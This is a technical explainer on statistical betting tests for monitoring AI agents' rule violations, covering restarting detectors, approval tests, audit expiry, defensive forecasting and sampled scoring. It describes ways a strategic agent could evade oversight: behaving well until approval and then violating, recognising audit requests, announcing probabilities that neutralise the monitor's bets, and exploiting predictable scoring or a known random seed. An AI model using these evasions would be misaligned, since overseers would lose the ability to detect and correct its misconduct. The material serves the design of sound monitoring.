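After 100 rounds without a violation, the account that opens in round 101 still has its original 1/10,302. Ten violations in a row multiply this by about 1.05 million, bringing that account alone above 100. The total across all accounts reaches 100 after nine violations, because the accounts that opened shortly before round 101 still have some of their money.

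The table also includes two restarting methods, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which react faster but give a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

| Clean rounds first | Violations in a row to reach 100: single bet | Capital spread over start times | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 124,000 | 22 | 4 | 2 |

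When the starting capital is divided among bets that start in different rounds, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the period of good conduct. How fast it grows depends on the share each bet receives. A share of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the bet that starts in round k lowers that bet's log wealth by about 2 log k. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses shares proportional to 1/(k(1 + log k)²), which shrink more slowly, so the leading term of the reduction is only log k. After a million clean rounds, 17 violations would then be enough for detection instead of 22.

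Liu and colleagues prove that some logarithmic delay is unavoidable for any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the tester knows exactly how the agent behaves before and after the change. In the worked example, an honest agent with a violation rate of exactly 5% produces nine violations in a row about once in 540 billion rounds. If nine in a row always triggered the alarm, this agent would be certain to trigger it eventually, so the test has to require more evidence as the run gets longer.

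Each account can also hold a mixture over violation rates, which extends the earlier bound on hidden misconduct to agents that change. If the alarm hasn't sounded, account k has multiplied its money by less than k(k + 1)/α. For any stretch of m rounds beginning in round k, it follows that

excess within the stretch < √(½·m·(log(k(k + 1)/α) + R_m)),

where R_m is the mixture's regret over m rounds. The bound holds for an agent that sees every account, and good conduct before round k no longer earns it any credit. Solving with relative entropy, as before, limits the excess in the 1,000 rounds after a million clean ones to about 70. Against a single mixture started in round 1, the agent could violate in all 1,000.

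Liu and colleagues built a monitor that works this way, restarting Cover's universal portfolio in every round. They tested it on artificial data and on a stream of photographs that later became corrupted. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary observations, their monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors did. But their theorem on detection delay assumes independent observations, so for an agent that reacts to the monitor, the guarantee has to come from the regret bound.

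Evidence of bad behavior can also appear late because of the tester rather than the agent. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study auditors who need time to find a kind of task on which an AI system performs badly. Bets placed during the search lose money, so this method, too, spreads the capital over possible start times. In one test case, a language model extracted patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. Spreading the capital improved detection when the auditor also adjusted the bets to an estimate of the failure rate, but made little difference when the bets were fixed.

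### Restarting the test with new money

Two older procedures remove the delay completely by giving Skeptic new money during the run. CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, tops his wealth up to 1 before any round in which it has fallen lower. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, adds a new unit before every round. If E_t is the factor for round t, the two running values are

C_t = E_t × max(C_{t−1}, 1) for CUSUM, and
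Q_t = E_t × (Q_{t−1} + 1) for Shiryaev–Roberts,

and both begin at 0. In a long clean period, C_t stays at 0.842, so four violations always take it past 100. Q_t settles at 5.33, because money from recent rounds hasn't yet disappeared. One violation then raises it to 25.3 and a second to 105.3.

These values are not e-processes, since Skeptic has put in more than his original unit. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) allows for the extra money by defining an e-detector, a nonnegative running value whose expected size under the null, whenever one stops, is at most the expected number of rounds so far. This limit grows by 1 each round, whereas the limit for an e-process stays at 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts value is an e-detector because Skeptic adds one unit per round and, under the null, places it only on fair or unfavourable bets. CUSUM is one too, because it keeps only the largest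 of the accounts that Shiryaev–Roberts adds together.

Suppose the alarm sounds when an e-detector reaches b, and let T be the round in which this happens. The detector's value at T is at least b, and its expected value there is at most the expected value of T. So the average time to a false alarm is at least b rounds. The proof doesn't require the rounds to be independent, and Shin and colleagues let an adversary choose when the change comes and what follows it. Their bounds on detection delay, however, assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it.

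### What restarting costs

Bounding the average time to a false alarm is a much weaker guarantee than bounding the probability of ever having one. For an agent whose violation rate is exactly 5%, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold of 100 raises a false alarm after 100 to 404 rounds on average. If the test restarts after each alarm, 10,000 rounds will produce about 25 or more false alarms. The original test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising one.

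A rule can also have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a rule that raises the alarm at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise after 200 rounds, has an average of just over 100 rounds. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors exclude such rules, because their chance of a false alarm within the first t rounds is at most t/b. If the end of the run depends on the data, the bound uses the average length of the run instead of t. Ramdas also proves that any alarm rule satisfying these bounds comes from some e-detector. If a tester inspects only some rounds, the false-alarm budget can grow with the number of inspections instead of the number of rounds.

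A tester who knows the length of the run can use this bound to choose a threshold. For 1,000 rounds, b = 100,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%. After 100 clean rounds, it then takes seven violations in a row to raise the alarm. Dividing a capital of 1 evenly among 1,000 starting rounds and raising the alarm at 100 gives almost the same test. The test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the shares add up to at most 1, but limits only how often false alarms occur if every round gets a full unit.

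Restarting helps less when the original bettor was already cautious. Vovk and colleagues gave an algorithm trained on white wines another 1,000 white wines to rate and then switched to red. With one scoring method, the original test detected the switch after a median of 70 red wines with a threshold of 100. CUSUM took 68 with a threshold of 10,000, and Shiryaev–Roberts took 64 with a threshold of 1,000,000, so restarting roughly made up for the much higher thresholds. The bettor had placed a third of its money in a position that doesn't bet and that loses less than 1% of its value per round, which limited its losses before the switch.

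Whether occasional false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it sends a log to a human reviewer, one false alarm every few hundred rounds may be tolerable. If it shuts the agent down permanently, an honest agent with a steady violation rate above zero will eventually be removed, so spreading the capital is the better choice. Restarting also doesn't help against an agent that stays below the bet's escape rate, because new money on the same bet tends to shrink too.

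### Approval that ends observation

All these remedies require someone to still be monitoring the agent when it changes, but in many assessments, a tester examines a system, approves it and leaves. Singh compares the resulting problem to the cars whose software kept emissions within the limits during official tests but not on the road.

An approval test reverses the worked example, so the null is that the agent's chance of a violation is at least 20% in every round, and Skeptic bets on clean rounds. A clean round multiplies his wealth by 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 and a violation multiplies it by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The tester approves the agent when the wealth reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, an agent whose chance of a violation never falls below 20% has at most a 1% chance of approval. An agent with no violations is approved after 27 rounds.

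Singh's Theorem 1 covers this test and every other approval procedure that meets five conditions.

- The agent learns of the approval before it next acts.
- The tester can't withdraw the approval.
- Nobody inspects what happens afterwards.
- While it holds back, the agent produces exactly the same pattern of observations as a well-behaved system. Matching the average violation rate is not enough.
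- After approval, the agent is able to violate with probability v in each round.

Let n be the total number of rounds, including those after approval, and let S₀ be the round in which the tester would approve a system that always behaves well. The theorem then states that an agent can achieve an expected number of violations after approval of

v × E[(n − S₀)₊],

where (n − S₀)₊ is the number of rounds left after approval, or zero if approval never comes.

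The agent in the proof behaves well until the tester approves it, then commits a violation with probability v in each remaining round. If a well-behaved system faces the same tester with the same random draws, the two have identical records until approval, so the tester approves both in the same round. Each round after approval adds v to the agent's expected number of violations, and summing over those rounds gives the formula.

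The theorem also covers testers who choose tasks adaptively or make private random draws. For the likelihood-ratio test above, Singh's Theorem 2 shows that an agent can do no better than to behave well until approval and misbehave afterwards, provided that misbehaving in one round doesn't affect the chances in later ones. If an agent misbehaves at the same rate throughout, a higher rate gives more violations but makes approval later or less likely. An agent that switches at approval avoids this trade-off.

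The formula suggests that a tester should approve as late as possible. An approval in the last of the n rounds does leave no time for violations within them, but approval normally allows the system to operate for longer. Corollary 1 deals with that further period. Its symbols are

- H, the number of further unobserved rounds that approval permits;
- p_clean, the chance of a violation per round in a system that continues to behave well, which must be below v;
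- γ, the largest chance the tester accepts of failing to approve a well-behaved system within the n rounds.

Compared with a system that continues to behave well, the switching agent commits on average at least

H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ)

additional violations. With H = 1,000, v = 0.20, p_clean = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, this is 1,000 × 0.19 × 0.95 = 180.5. Nothing in the formula refers to the quality of the test. A longer or stricter assessment supports a stronger claim about the assessed period, but as long as it approves well-behaved systems equally often, the bound for the later period is the same. A tester can always bring the bound to zero by approving nobody, which is why the corollary needs γ.

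### Why the guarantee still holds

This result is consistent with the guarantee against false approval, which covers only agents whose chance of a violation stays at or above 20% throughout the assessment. The switching agent behaved well during the assessment, so approving it was correct for the hypothesis being tested. The mistake is to treat evidence about the assessed rounds as evidence about later ones.

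Zhou and colleagues prove a related result about audits in which the auditor has up to m observations to find a kind of task on which the system fails. Before all m observations have been used, no test that stays valid at every moment can pass a sound system more often than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a failure in the remaining observations.

An agent can also pass testing and behave badly later without detecting that it has been approved. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers systems that behave differently under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If the condition occurs in a fraction ε of test cases, m independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the unavoidable error in estimating the risk is proportional to this probability. With ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 cases, the tester misses the condition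 about 90% of the time. More test cases lower this probability, but they don't help against an agent that waits for approval.

The test above can even approve an agent whose violation rate is always above the 5% limit. Given enough time, it almost surely approves any agent with a steady rate of up to 11%, because it was built only to rule out a rate of 20%.

### Observation after approval

A better test can't reduce the bound, so the tester has to change one of the conditions it depends on. Singh mainly proposes continuing to observe the agent after approval and stopping it permanently if the alarm sounds. The mixture bound on the excess then applies to the deployment itself.

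The corollary counts violations above the honest rate, p_clean, whereas the mixture's excess is relative to the limit, p0. Comparing the two therefore requires adding (p0 − p_clean)H to the mixture's excess. With a limit of 5% and the numbers above, the mixture's total is 71 additional violations over 1,000 rounds, compared with 180.5 for the unobserved agent. Over a million rounds, the totals are about 41,000 and 180,500.

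The tester needs both a record of violations and the power to withdraw approval. Without that power, the agent loses nothing by continuing, and the power is useless without the record. Even with both, the tester can't undo violations that came before the alarm, so one irreversible act may do all the damage the agent intended. According to Singh, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST already calls for monitoring after deployment, and the EU's AI Act includes a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems. The theorem gives a statistical reason for such rules but doesn't show how to comply with them.

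### Audits that expire

Giving each approval an expiry date limits H. If an approval lasts 1,000 rounds, the agent in the example can commit about 180 additional violations before the next audit. But the total keeps growing with each approval if the agent recognises every audit and behaves well during it. If each audit takes 100 rounds, the agent is unobserved in 91% of all rounds and can commit about 1,800 additional violations over ten approvals.

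The result is much better if the new audit also covers the records kept since the last one. Skeptic can then place his usual bets on those rounds in order, without looking ahead. The only difference from live monitoring is that the alarm comes late, so the agent can commit violations for at most one additional approval period before the tester withdraws approval. This requires complete records that the agent can't alter.

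Audits can also go out of date even when the system isn't behaving strategically. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months with 248,400 queries in total. By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four models audited in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

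New York City requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias, and an audit result can serve as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and that they missed the promised notice period in both cases that could be checked. An audit can therefore still count as evidence after the model it tested has been changed or retired. Facchini proposes that a change of model should require a new audit, that providers should have to announce such changes, and that every response should include a record of the model version that produced it.

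These measures address changes made by the provider. They would not catch the agent in Singh's theorem, which can change its behaviour while the model and version number stay the same. For that agent, the tester has to either keep observing or repeat the audit often enough that the worst the agent could do between audits would be acceptable.

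## When the agent states its own probabilities

An agent that announces its own chance of failure before each round can stop Skeptic's wealth from growing, whatever happens afterwards and however little the agent knows. This works only if the agent can see how Skeptic's stake depends on the announced number, and if small changes in the number don't make the stake jump. A broader result is that an expert who knows nothing can pass almost any test that a fully informed forecaster would pass. The known exceptions require more from the expert, or more data, than most monitors can get. If Skeptic instead bets against a limit set by the tester, the agent loses this defence because it no longer chooses the odds.

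Here the agent plays Forecaster. Suppose a coding agent reports, before each task, the probability p that its program will fail the tests, and let Y be 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is now that, given the past, the chance of failure in each round is the p the agent announced. As before, a stake s changes Skeptic's wealth by s(Y − p), but s may now be positive (a bet on failure) or negative (a bet on success).

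### The forecast that stops the bet

In the version of the game Vovk and colleagues analyse, Skeptic begins each round by announcing a formula S(p) that gives the stake for each probability p the agent might report. The agent then picks p, and the outcome follows. For example, with S(p) = 0.3 − p, Skeptic bets on failure if the agent reports less than 30% and on success if it reports more.

| Reported chance of failure | Stake | Change in wealth if the program fails | Change if it succeeds |
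|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.12 | +0.18 |

An agent that reports 0.3 leaves Skeptic with no bet. This works just as well if the program is certain to fail.

The theorem is that such an answer exists in every round if S is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. The proof has three cases.

- If S(p) is zero for some p, the agent reports that p. The stake is then zero and the wealth stays where it is.
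- If S(p) is positive for every p, the agent reports 1. Since Y − 1 is either 0 or −1, Skeptic gains nothing from a failure and loses his stake after a success.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, the agent reports 0. Since Y is either 0 or 1, Skeptic gains nothing from a success and loses after a failure.

No other case is possible, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. Skeptic's wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, so an alarm set at 100 never sounds.

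Vovk and colleagues call this defensive forecasting. The proof assumes nothing about the outcomes. They may follow no pattern, or an adversary may choose them after seeing the forecast. Skeptic may use a new formula each round, as long as the agent sees it before reporting.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a short procedure for the calculation, which takes little computation. The agent reports 1 if S(1) is zero or positive, and 0 if S(0) is zero or negative. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so the agent can find a zero by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. An approximate zero is good enough if the approximation improves as the run goes on. Perdomo and Recht describe the method as bookkeeping, since the forecasts correct past errors and require no insight into the future.

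### Calibration without knowledge

These forecasts depend on what Skeptic bets on. Perdomo and Recht show that if Skeptic tests only whether the average forecast matches the overall failure rate, the defensive agent repeats the last result, forecasting a 100% chance of failure after a failure and 0% after a success. The sum of the forecasts stays within 1 of the number of failures, so after 1,000 tasks the average forecast and the failure rate differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the agent forecasts a 0% chance of failure before every failure that follows a success.

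Calibration is a stricter test. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the rounds with a forecast near 30% end in failure, and likewise for every other number. Skeptic can test this at 30% with an account used only when the forecast p is close to 0.3. Let I(p) be a weight that equals 1 at p = 0.3 and falls smoothly to 0 a short distance to either side. In each round, Skeptic stakes the fraction ε·I(p) of the account's money on failure, where ε is at most ½.

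The money in the account is then multiplied by 1 + ε·I(p)(Y − p) each round. Because log(1 + x) is at least x − x² when x lies between −½ and ½, the log of the account's total growth is at least

ε·Σ I(p)(Y − p) − ε²·Σ I(p).

If the account has grown by no more than a factor C, and N = Σ I(p) counts the rounds with forecasts near 30%, it follows that

average of (Y − p) over those rounds ≤ log C/(εN) + ε.

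A second account that bets on success limits the error in the other direction. Suppose Skeptic splits his wealth equally among 40 accounts, one for each direction at each of 20 forecast levels. A defensive agent keeps his total wealth from ever exceeding 1, so no account can grow more than fortyfold. With ε = 0.02 and N = 10,000, the failure rate near each level is within 3.9 percentage points of the forecasts. The agent achieves this on every possible sequence of outcomes without knowing why its programs fail.

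Vovk and colleagues simplified this strategy and tried it on artificial data. Their rule is to find a number p at which the errors of past forecasts cancel out, giving the most weight to forecasts close to p. On 1,000 random bits it gave almost the same forecasts as a running average. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly, and during a final 1,000 ones they rose again after stalling around 0.5.

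Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose easy and hard tasks alternate, and the agent's programs always pass on the easy ones and always fail on the hard ones. An agent that reports a 50% chance of passing every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help an operator decide which programs to review.

Perdomo and Recht give a stranger example, in which the agent forecasts an amount instead of a probability. Suppose an agent has to state an upper limit on the cost of each task that should hold 90% of the time. Without looking at any costs, it can state an absurdly high limit for nine tasks out of ten and an impossibly low one for the tenth, and its limits will hold almost exactly 90% of the time.

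A better Skeptic bets separately on easy and hard tasks. The theorem still applies, since the stake may depend on anything known before the forecast. But the agent now has to be calibrated on each kind of task, so after enough rounds its forecasts will differ between the two. The tester can therefore force the forecasts to become informative. Perdomo and Recht also derive defensive forecasts that compete with a panel of N experts. After T rounds, their mean squared error exceeds that of the best expert by at most log N/(2T), which is 0.0023 for 100 experts and 1,000 rounds. This guarantees very little if all the experts are bad.

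### Stakes that jump

The defence can fail if the stake changes abruptly. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) describes a Skeptic who bets according to p and his current wealth W. When p is below 0.5, he stakes W/(1 − p) on failure, and the outcome is a failure. When p is 0.5 or more, he stakes W/p on success, and the outcome is a success. His wealth therefore doubles in every round and passes 100 in round 7. The agent cannot prevent this, because the stake jumps from about +2W to −2W at p = 0.5 without passing through zero.

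This requires outcomes that depend on the forecast, which can happen in practice. Suppose a reviewer repairs every program with a reported risk of at least 50%, and every other program fails. Programs then work when the agent reports a high risk of failure and fail when it reports a low one.

Even then, a Skeptic whose stake varies continuously with the forecast gains nothing. If he replaces the jump with a steep straight line between 0.49 and 0.51, the stake is zero at 0.5, so the agent reports 0.5. Vovk and colleagues show that their calibration strategy's forecasts approach 0.5 in this situation. The agent is badly miscalibrated if one separates the forecasts just below 0.5 from the rest, but nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision can detect this. To profit, Skeptic has to bet in opposite directions when the forecast is 0.49999 and when it is 0.5.

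If Skeptic's stake jumps at some reported probability, the agent can limit his average gain by randomising between reports on either side of the jump. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to report a 0.4999 or 0.5 probability that the program will fail. If the program fails, Skeptic gains W when the report was 0.4999 and loses W when it was 0.5, so his average gain is zero. If the program succeeds, he loses 0.9996W or gains W respectively, an average gain of 0.0002W. The agent can make this average gain as small as it likes by moving the two reports closer together.

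Vovk and Shafer prove that some random choice of forecasts works against any betting strategy, continuous or not. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the result by smoothing the stakes and applying the continuous theorem. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the agent needs to randomize between only two forecasts, which can be arbitrarily close together. If it shrinks the gap between them fast enough, it can keep Skeptic's expected wealth below 1 plus any positive amount it chooses. His chance of ever reaching 100 is then at most slightly above 1%, roughly the bound for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

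However, the outcome must not depend on the coin toss. Vovk and Shafer's forecaster meets this condition by hiding each number until the outcome is known. In the reviewer example, the reported number triggers the review, so Skeptic keeps doubling his wealth no matter how the agent randomises.

The agent must also be able to state ever finer probabilities for randomisation to work as a defence. V'yugin (2008) proves in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that randomisation fails if the possible forecasts always stay at least a fixed distance Δ apart. An adversary who knows the odds of the agent's random draw can then choose outcomes that make Skeptic's capital grow without limit, provided that Skeptic may also bet against the agent's random numbers. A tester who accepts only whole percentages therefore weakens the agent's defence. The gain is modest because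 the proof guarantees a calibration error of only Δ/4, here a quarter of a percentage point, and only when outcomes react to the forecasts.

### An ignorant expert can pass

Economists have asked whether any other way of testing a forecaster does better than betting. In their version, an expert claims to know the probabilities of future events, and a tester passes or fails the expert by comparing the forecasts with what happens. An expert who really knows the probabilities should pass a reasonable test with probability at least 1 − ε. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an expert who knows nothing can also pass any such test, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

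In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) set out the argument by treating the test as a game between the expert and nature.

1. Nature picks a random process that will generate the data. The expert picks a theory, which is a process to forecast from, and may draw it at random.
2. If the expert knew nature's choice, he would announce it and pass with a chance of at least 1 − ε.
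3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a game of this kind, moving first costs the expert practically nothing, as long as he may randomise.
4. So one random choice of theories passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε − δ against every process nature might pick, where δ is as small as he likes. This includes the processes that produce one particular sequence with certainty.

A test with a single round shows why an ignorant expert may have to randomise. Suppose an expert passes if he gives the actual outcome the larger probability, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 counts as predicting failure. An informed expert passes at least half the time, and exactly half the time if the true chance is 50%. An ignorant expert who always puts the probability of failure at 0.6 fails the test whenever the program succeeds. If he instead tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.6, he has a 50%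 chance of passing whatever the program does, the same minimum as an informed expert.

For a betting test over a fixed number of rounds with the alarm at 100, ε is at most 0.01, so an ignorant expert can pass with a probability as close to 99% as he likes. The minimax argument proves that forecasts achieving this exist but, unlike the search for a zero stake, doesn't provide a way to find them.

Sandroni's result covers tests with a fixed end. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends it to tests whose verdict may depend on the entire infinite record. The test may depend only on the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, and it must be a Borel function, a technical condition that any test of practical interest satisfies. Nature may now react to past forecasts. If the expert knew how nature reacts, he could work out the true chance in each round and announce it. A theorem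 by Donald Martin on infinite games shows that he can again do almost as well without that knowledge. Shmaya also proves that the result holds if the expert has to forecast any finite number of rounds ahead.

Keeping the choice of test secret does not help if the expert knows the probability of each test being chosen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, prove this for random choices among tests that use only the forecasts made along the way. For example, suppose Skeptic stakes either 0.3 − p or 0.5 − p with equal probability, and the agent knows these odds but not the draw. The average stake is 0.4 − p, so the agent reports p = 0.4. Skeptic then stakes −0.1 or +0.1, and his expected gain is zero whether or not the program fails, provided the outcome doesn't depend on his draw.

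### Tests that an ignorant expert cannot be sure to pass

The impossibility results depend on what the expert has to submit, which processes the tester considers possible and how much data there is.

| What the expert submits | Possible processes | Record | Can an ignorant expert always pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts round by round | All | Finite | Yes | Sandroni |
| Forecasts round by round | All | Infinite | Yes | Shmaya |
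| Forecasts round by round | Exchangeable | Finite | Yes | Sandroni and Shmaya |
| Forecasts round by round | Exchangeable | Infinite | No, if the tester picks the right test | Sandroni and Shmaya |
| A complete theory in advance | All | Infinite | No, if the tester picks the right test | Olszewski and Sandroni |

Olszewski and Sandroni's expert must state, before any data arrive, what he would forecast after every possible history, including those that never occur. The tester fixes a list of infinite sequences s₁, s₂, … such that every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. For each k = 1, 2, …, she gives each sᵢ a neighbourhood, made up of all other sequences that share its first t outcomes. She chooses t large enough that this neighbourhood has probability at most 1/2^(k+i) under the expert's theory, so for a given k the neighbourhoods together have probability at most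 1/2^k. She rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not on her list but lies in one of the neighbourhoods for every k.

A true theory fails this test with probability zero, because 1/2^k goes to zero as k grows. But however an ignorant expert randomizes over theories, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail. This is because the list of sequences is the same for every theory, and close enough to each listed sequence, the rejection regions of nearly all the theories he might draw overlap.

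These sequences form a topologically large set, but such a set can have probability zero. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and they don't confidently recommend the test. For any finite list of processes, the expert can still choose theories that almost surely pass if one of those processes generates the data. A modified version of the test can reject after finitely many rounds, but it has a small chance of rejecting the true theory.

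Requiring a forecast for every possible history is more realistic for software than for a human expert, who could not supply them all. A frozen copy of the forecasting program, deposited before the first round, determines the forecast for each history.

**Fewer possible theories.** A process is exchangeable if the probability of a record depends only on how many failures it contains, not on their order. Every such process is equivalent to tossing a coin whose unknown bias was drawn once from some distribution. Sandroni and Shmaya show that restricting both nature and the expert to exchangeable processes doesn't help the tester if the record is finite, however long it is. With an infinite record, the tester can learn the exact bias and work out from the forecasts the exact distribution from which the expert claims it was drawn. She can then test that distribution against the bias with a method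 like Olszewski and Sandroni's, but a very accurate estimate of the bias isn't enough for this.

An expert can fail this test and still be useful. Someone who starts by considering every bias equally likely will eventually make forecasts close to the true probability for every exchangeable process, but a tester can still show that he knew nothing at the start. When all processes are possible, an ignorant expert can pass every test covered by Shmaya's theorem, even though he can't learn to forecast every process.

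A much stricter restriction works with finite data. Suppose the failure rate is constant, the rounds are independent, and the expert must name the rate once and can't change it. The tester passes him if the observed rate over 10,000 rounds is within 1.3 percentage points of his number. An expert who knows the rate passes at least about 99% of the time. If he guesses instead, then however he randomises, there is some observed rate at which he passes at most 1 time in 38, because 38 separate intervals, each 2.6 points wide, fit between 0 and 100%. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the constant-rate processes don't form a convex set, since a mixture of two of them is not a process with a constant, known rate. The test works because the expert can't correct his forecasts during it, but it would also fail an honest agent that improves with practice.

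**Rival experts.** Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and Feinberg and Stewart, study how to test several experts at once. Olszewski and Sandroni cite this work but leave open whether their own results extend to that setting. In a betting test, Skeptic can compare the agent's forecast p with a rival's forecast q by betting the likelihood ratio of q to p. If the rival correctly forecasts 20% and the agent forecasts 5%, this is the bet from the worked example, and the alarm sounds after about 33 rounds.

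The stake in this bet is zero when p = q, so an agent that sees the rival's forecast first will copy it. The tester should therefore collect both forecasts before revealing either. Even then, the value of the comparison depends on the rival's skill. If neither forecaster knows anything, Skeptic's low wealth is little evidence that the agent's probabilities are good.

A forecasting strategy that passes a test may exist but be impossible or hard to compute. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* recounts Leonid Levin's 1976 proof that some forecasting strategy passes a universal test of randomness, but that strategy is not computable. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to cheat, even though it uses only the forecasts made along the way.

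Ordinary betting monitors offer little protection of this kind. An agent that can evaluate Skeptic's formula once can usually evaluate it ten times, and the search for a zero requires little more than that. To make the defence hard, the tester would need stakes that the agent can't evaluate before it has to report.

### What a pass means for a monitor

A wealth of 100 is still strong evidence that the announced probabilities were wrong. A low wealth is much weaker evidence that they were right, because it shows only that the outcomes were consistent with them in the respects on which Skeptic bet. The agent may have known the true probabilities, or it may have known the bets and announced probabilities that made them unprofitable.

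Low wealth for Skeptic also doesn't show that the agent behaved well, because a coding agent usually influences the outcomes it forecasts. An agent that reports a 90% chance of failure each round and fails in 90% of rounds is perfectly calibrated, and Skeptic can't win a single bet against one that reports 100% and always fails. To judge whether the agent is safe, a tester has to look at how high its forecast failure probabilities are as well as how accurate they are.

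*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* notes that the literature on testing experts does not specify how the tester benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. A monitor usually benefits by using this information to make a decision, such as which programs to review, so the bets should concern the distinctions that matter for that decision. If reviewers treat payments differently from other tasks, Skeptic should bet on payments separately, because the defensive agent will then have to forecast them separately too.

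The defence works only if the agent is free to report any number from 0 to 1, including 1 when Skeptic's stake is always positive. A limit set from outside removes that freedom. Suppose Skeptic still uses the formula 0.3 − p, but the tester fixes p at a limit rate of 0.05. The stake is then 0.25 in every round. A violation adds 0.2375 to Skeptic's wealth and a clean round subtracts 0.0125, so he gains on average whenever the agent's violation rate exceeds 5%. The agent can only change its behaviour, and a mixture bet limits how many excess violations it can hide.

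The tester can still ask for forecasts and use them to decide which tasks to review, but must not use them to set the price of the bet on the limit. If a forecast of 40% raised that price to 0.40, an agent could violate the limit without failing the test by announcing that it would.

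## What the agent must not foresee or alter

Skeptic's wealth depends only on recorded violations, so every guarantee so far applies only to the record. A tester who scores only some rounds can still get valid evidence about all of them, provided the agent can't foresee which rounds will be scored and can't alter the record afterwards. Scoring fewer rounds does let an agent hide more misconduct. No betting rule can make up for a scorer that misses violations in the rounds it checks.

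### Drawing rounds after the agent has acted

Scoring a round may require an expert to read a long log, so the tester might score only 100 rounds out of 1,000. If the agent knows that the tester scores every tenth round, it can comply in those rounds and violate in the other 900. With a limit rate of 0.05, its excess is then 850, while Skeptic's wealth only falls. The test is still correct for the scored rounds, but it doesn't measure violations in the unscored ones.

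Suppose the tester waits until a block of ten rounds is over, then picks one round at random and scores it. If v of the ten rounds contain a violation, the scored round contains one with probability v/10, no matter what the agent knew about the betting rule or the wealth. The expected excess in the scored round is therefore a tenth of the block's excess. Over the whole run, the agent's expected total excess is ten times its expected excess in the scored rounds.

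With α = 0.01, the mixture bound from Singh limits the excess among 100 scored rounds to about 27. The expected excess over all 1,000 rounds is therefore at most about 270, compared with 91 when the tester scores every round. Calculating the mixture's wealth directly gives smaller limits of 10 among the scored rounds and 100 overall, compared with 31 when every round is scored. On either calculation, scoring a tenth of the rounds roughly triples the excess the agent can hide. In general, scoring a fraction q of the rounds multiplies that excess by about 1/√q.

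The bound for full scoring holds in every run, but the bound for sampling holds only on average over the draws. An agent that commits one violation in each of ten blocks has a 35% chance that the tester scores none of them. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting frequent, minor violations. If a single action could be catastrophic, the tester has to check every round in which it could happen.

The draw may also come before the agent acts, as long as it stays secret. But testers usually produce random numbers with a program that computes the whole list from one starting number, the seed, so an agent that learns the seed knows every later draw. Testers can avoid having to keep the seed secret by picking it after the agent has acted.

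Tests that send specially prepared tasks can't wait in this way, because the agent sees each task before responding. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, studied this problem in companies that host other developers' language models. A host that recognises audit requests can answer them with the advertised model and use a cheaper one for its other customers, so the audit measures only the requests that look like audits. Keeping the questions secret until they are sent stops the host from preparing answers, but the host may still recognise them as audit questions, and Wu and colleagues don't guarantee detection in that case. Some AI models can also tell when someone is evaluating them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems are losing several of the properties that monitoring relies on.

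### Weighting by the chance of being scored

Scoring risky rounds more often than routine ones can cause false alarms, just as assigning more hard tasks can. Suppose again that an agent violates on 9% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones, and that each task is equally likely to be hard or easy, so the agent meets the 5% limit. If the tester scores 18% of the hard rounds and 2% of the easy ones, 8.2% of the scored rounds contain violations.

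The solution is to divide each recorded violation by the chance that the tester would score that round. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, prove that a betting test remains valid with this weighting. For a test of an upper limit, the wealth changes in each round by the factor

1 + λ_t(L_t·Y_t/q_t − p0),

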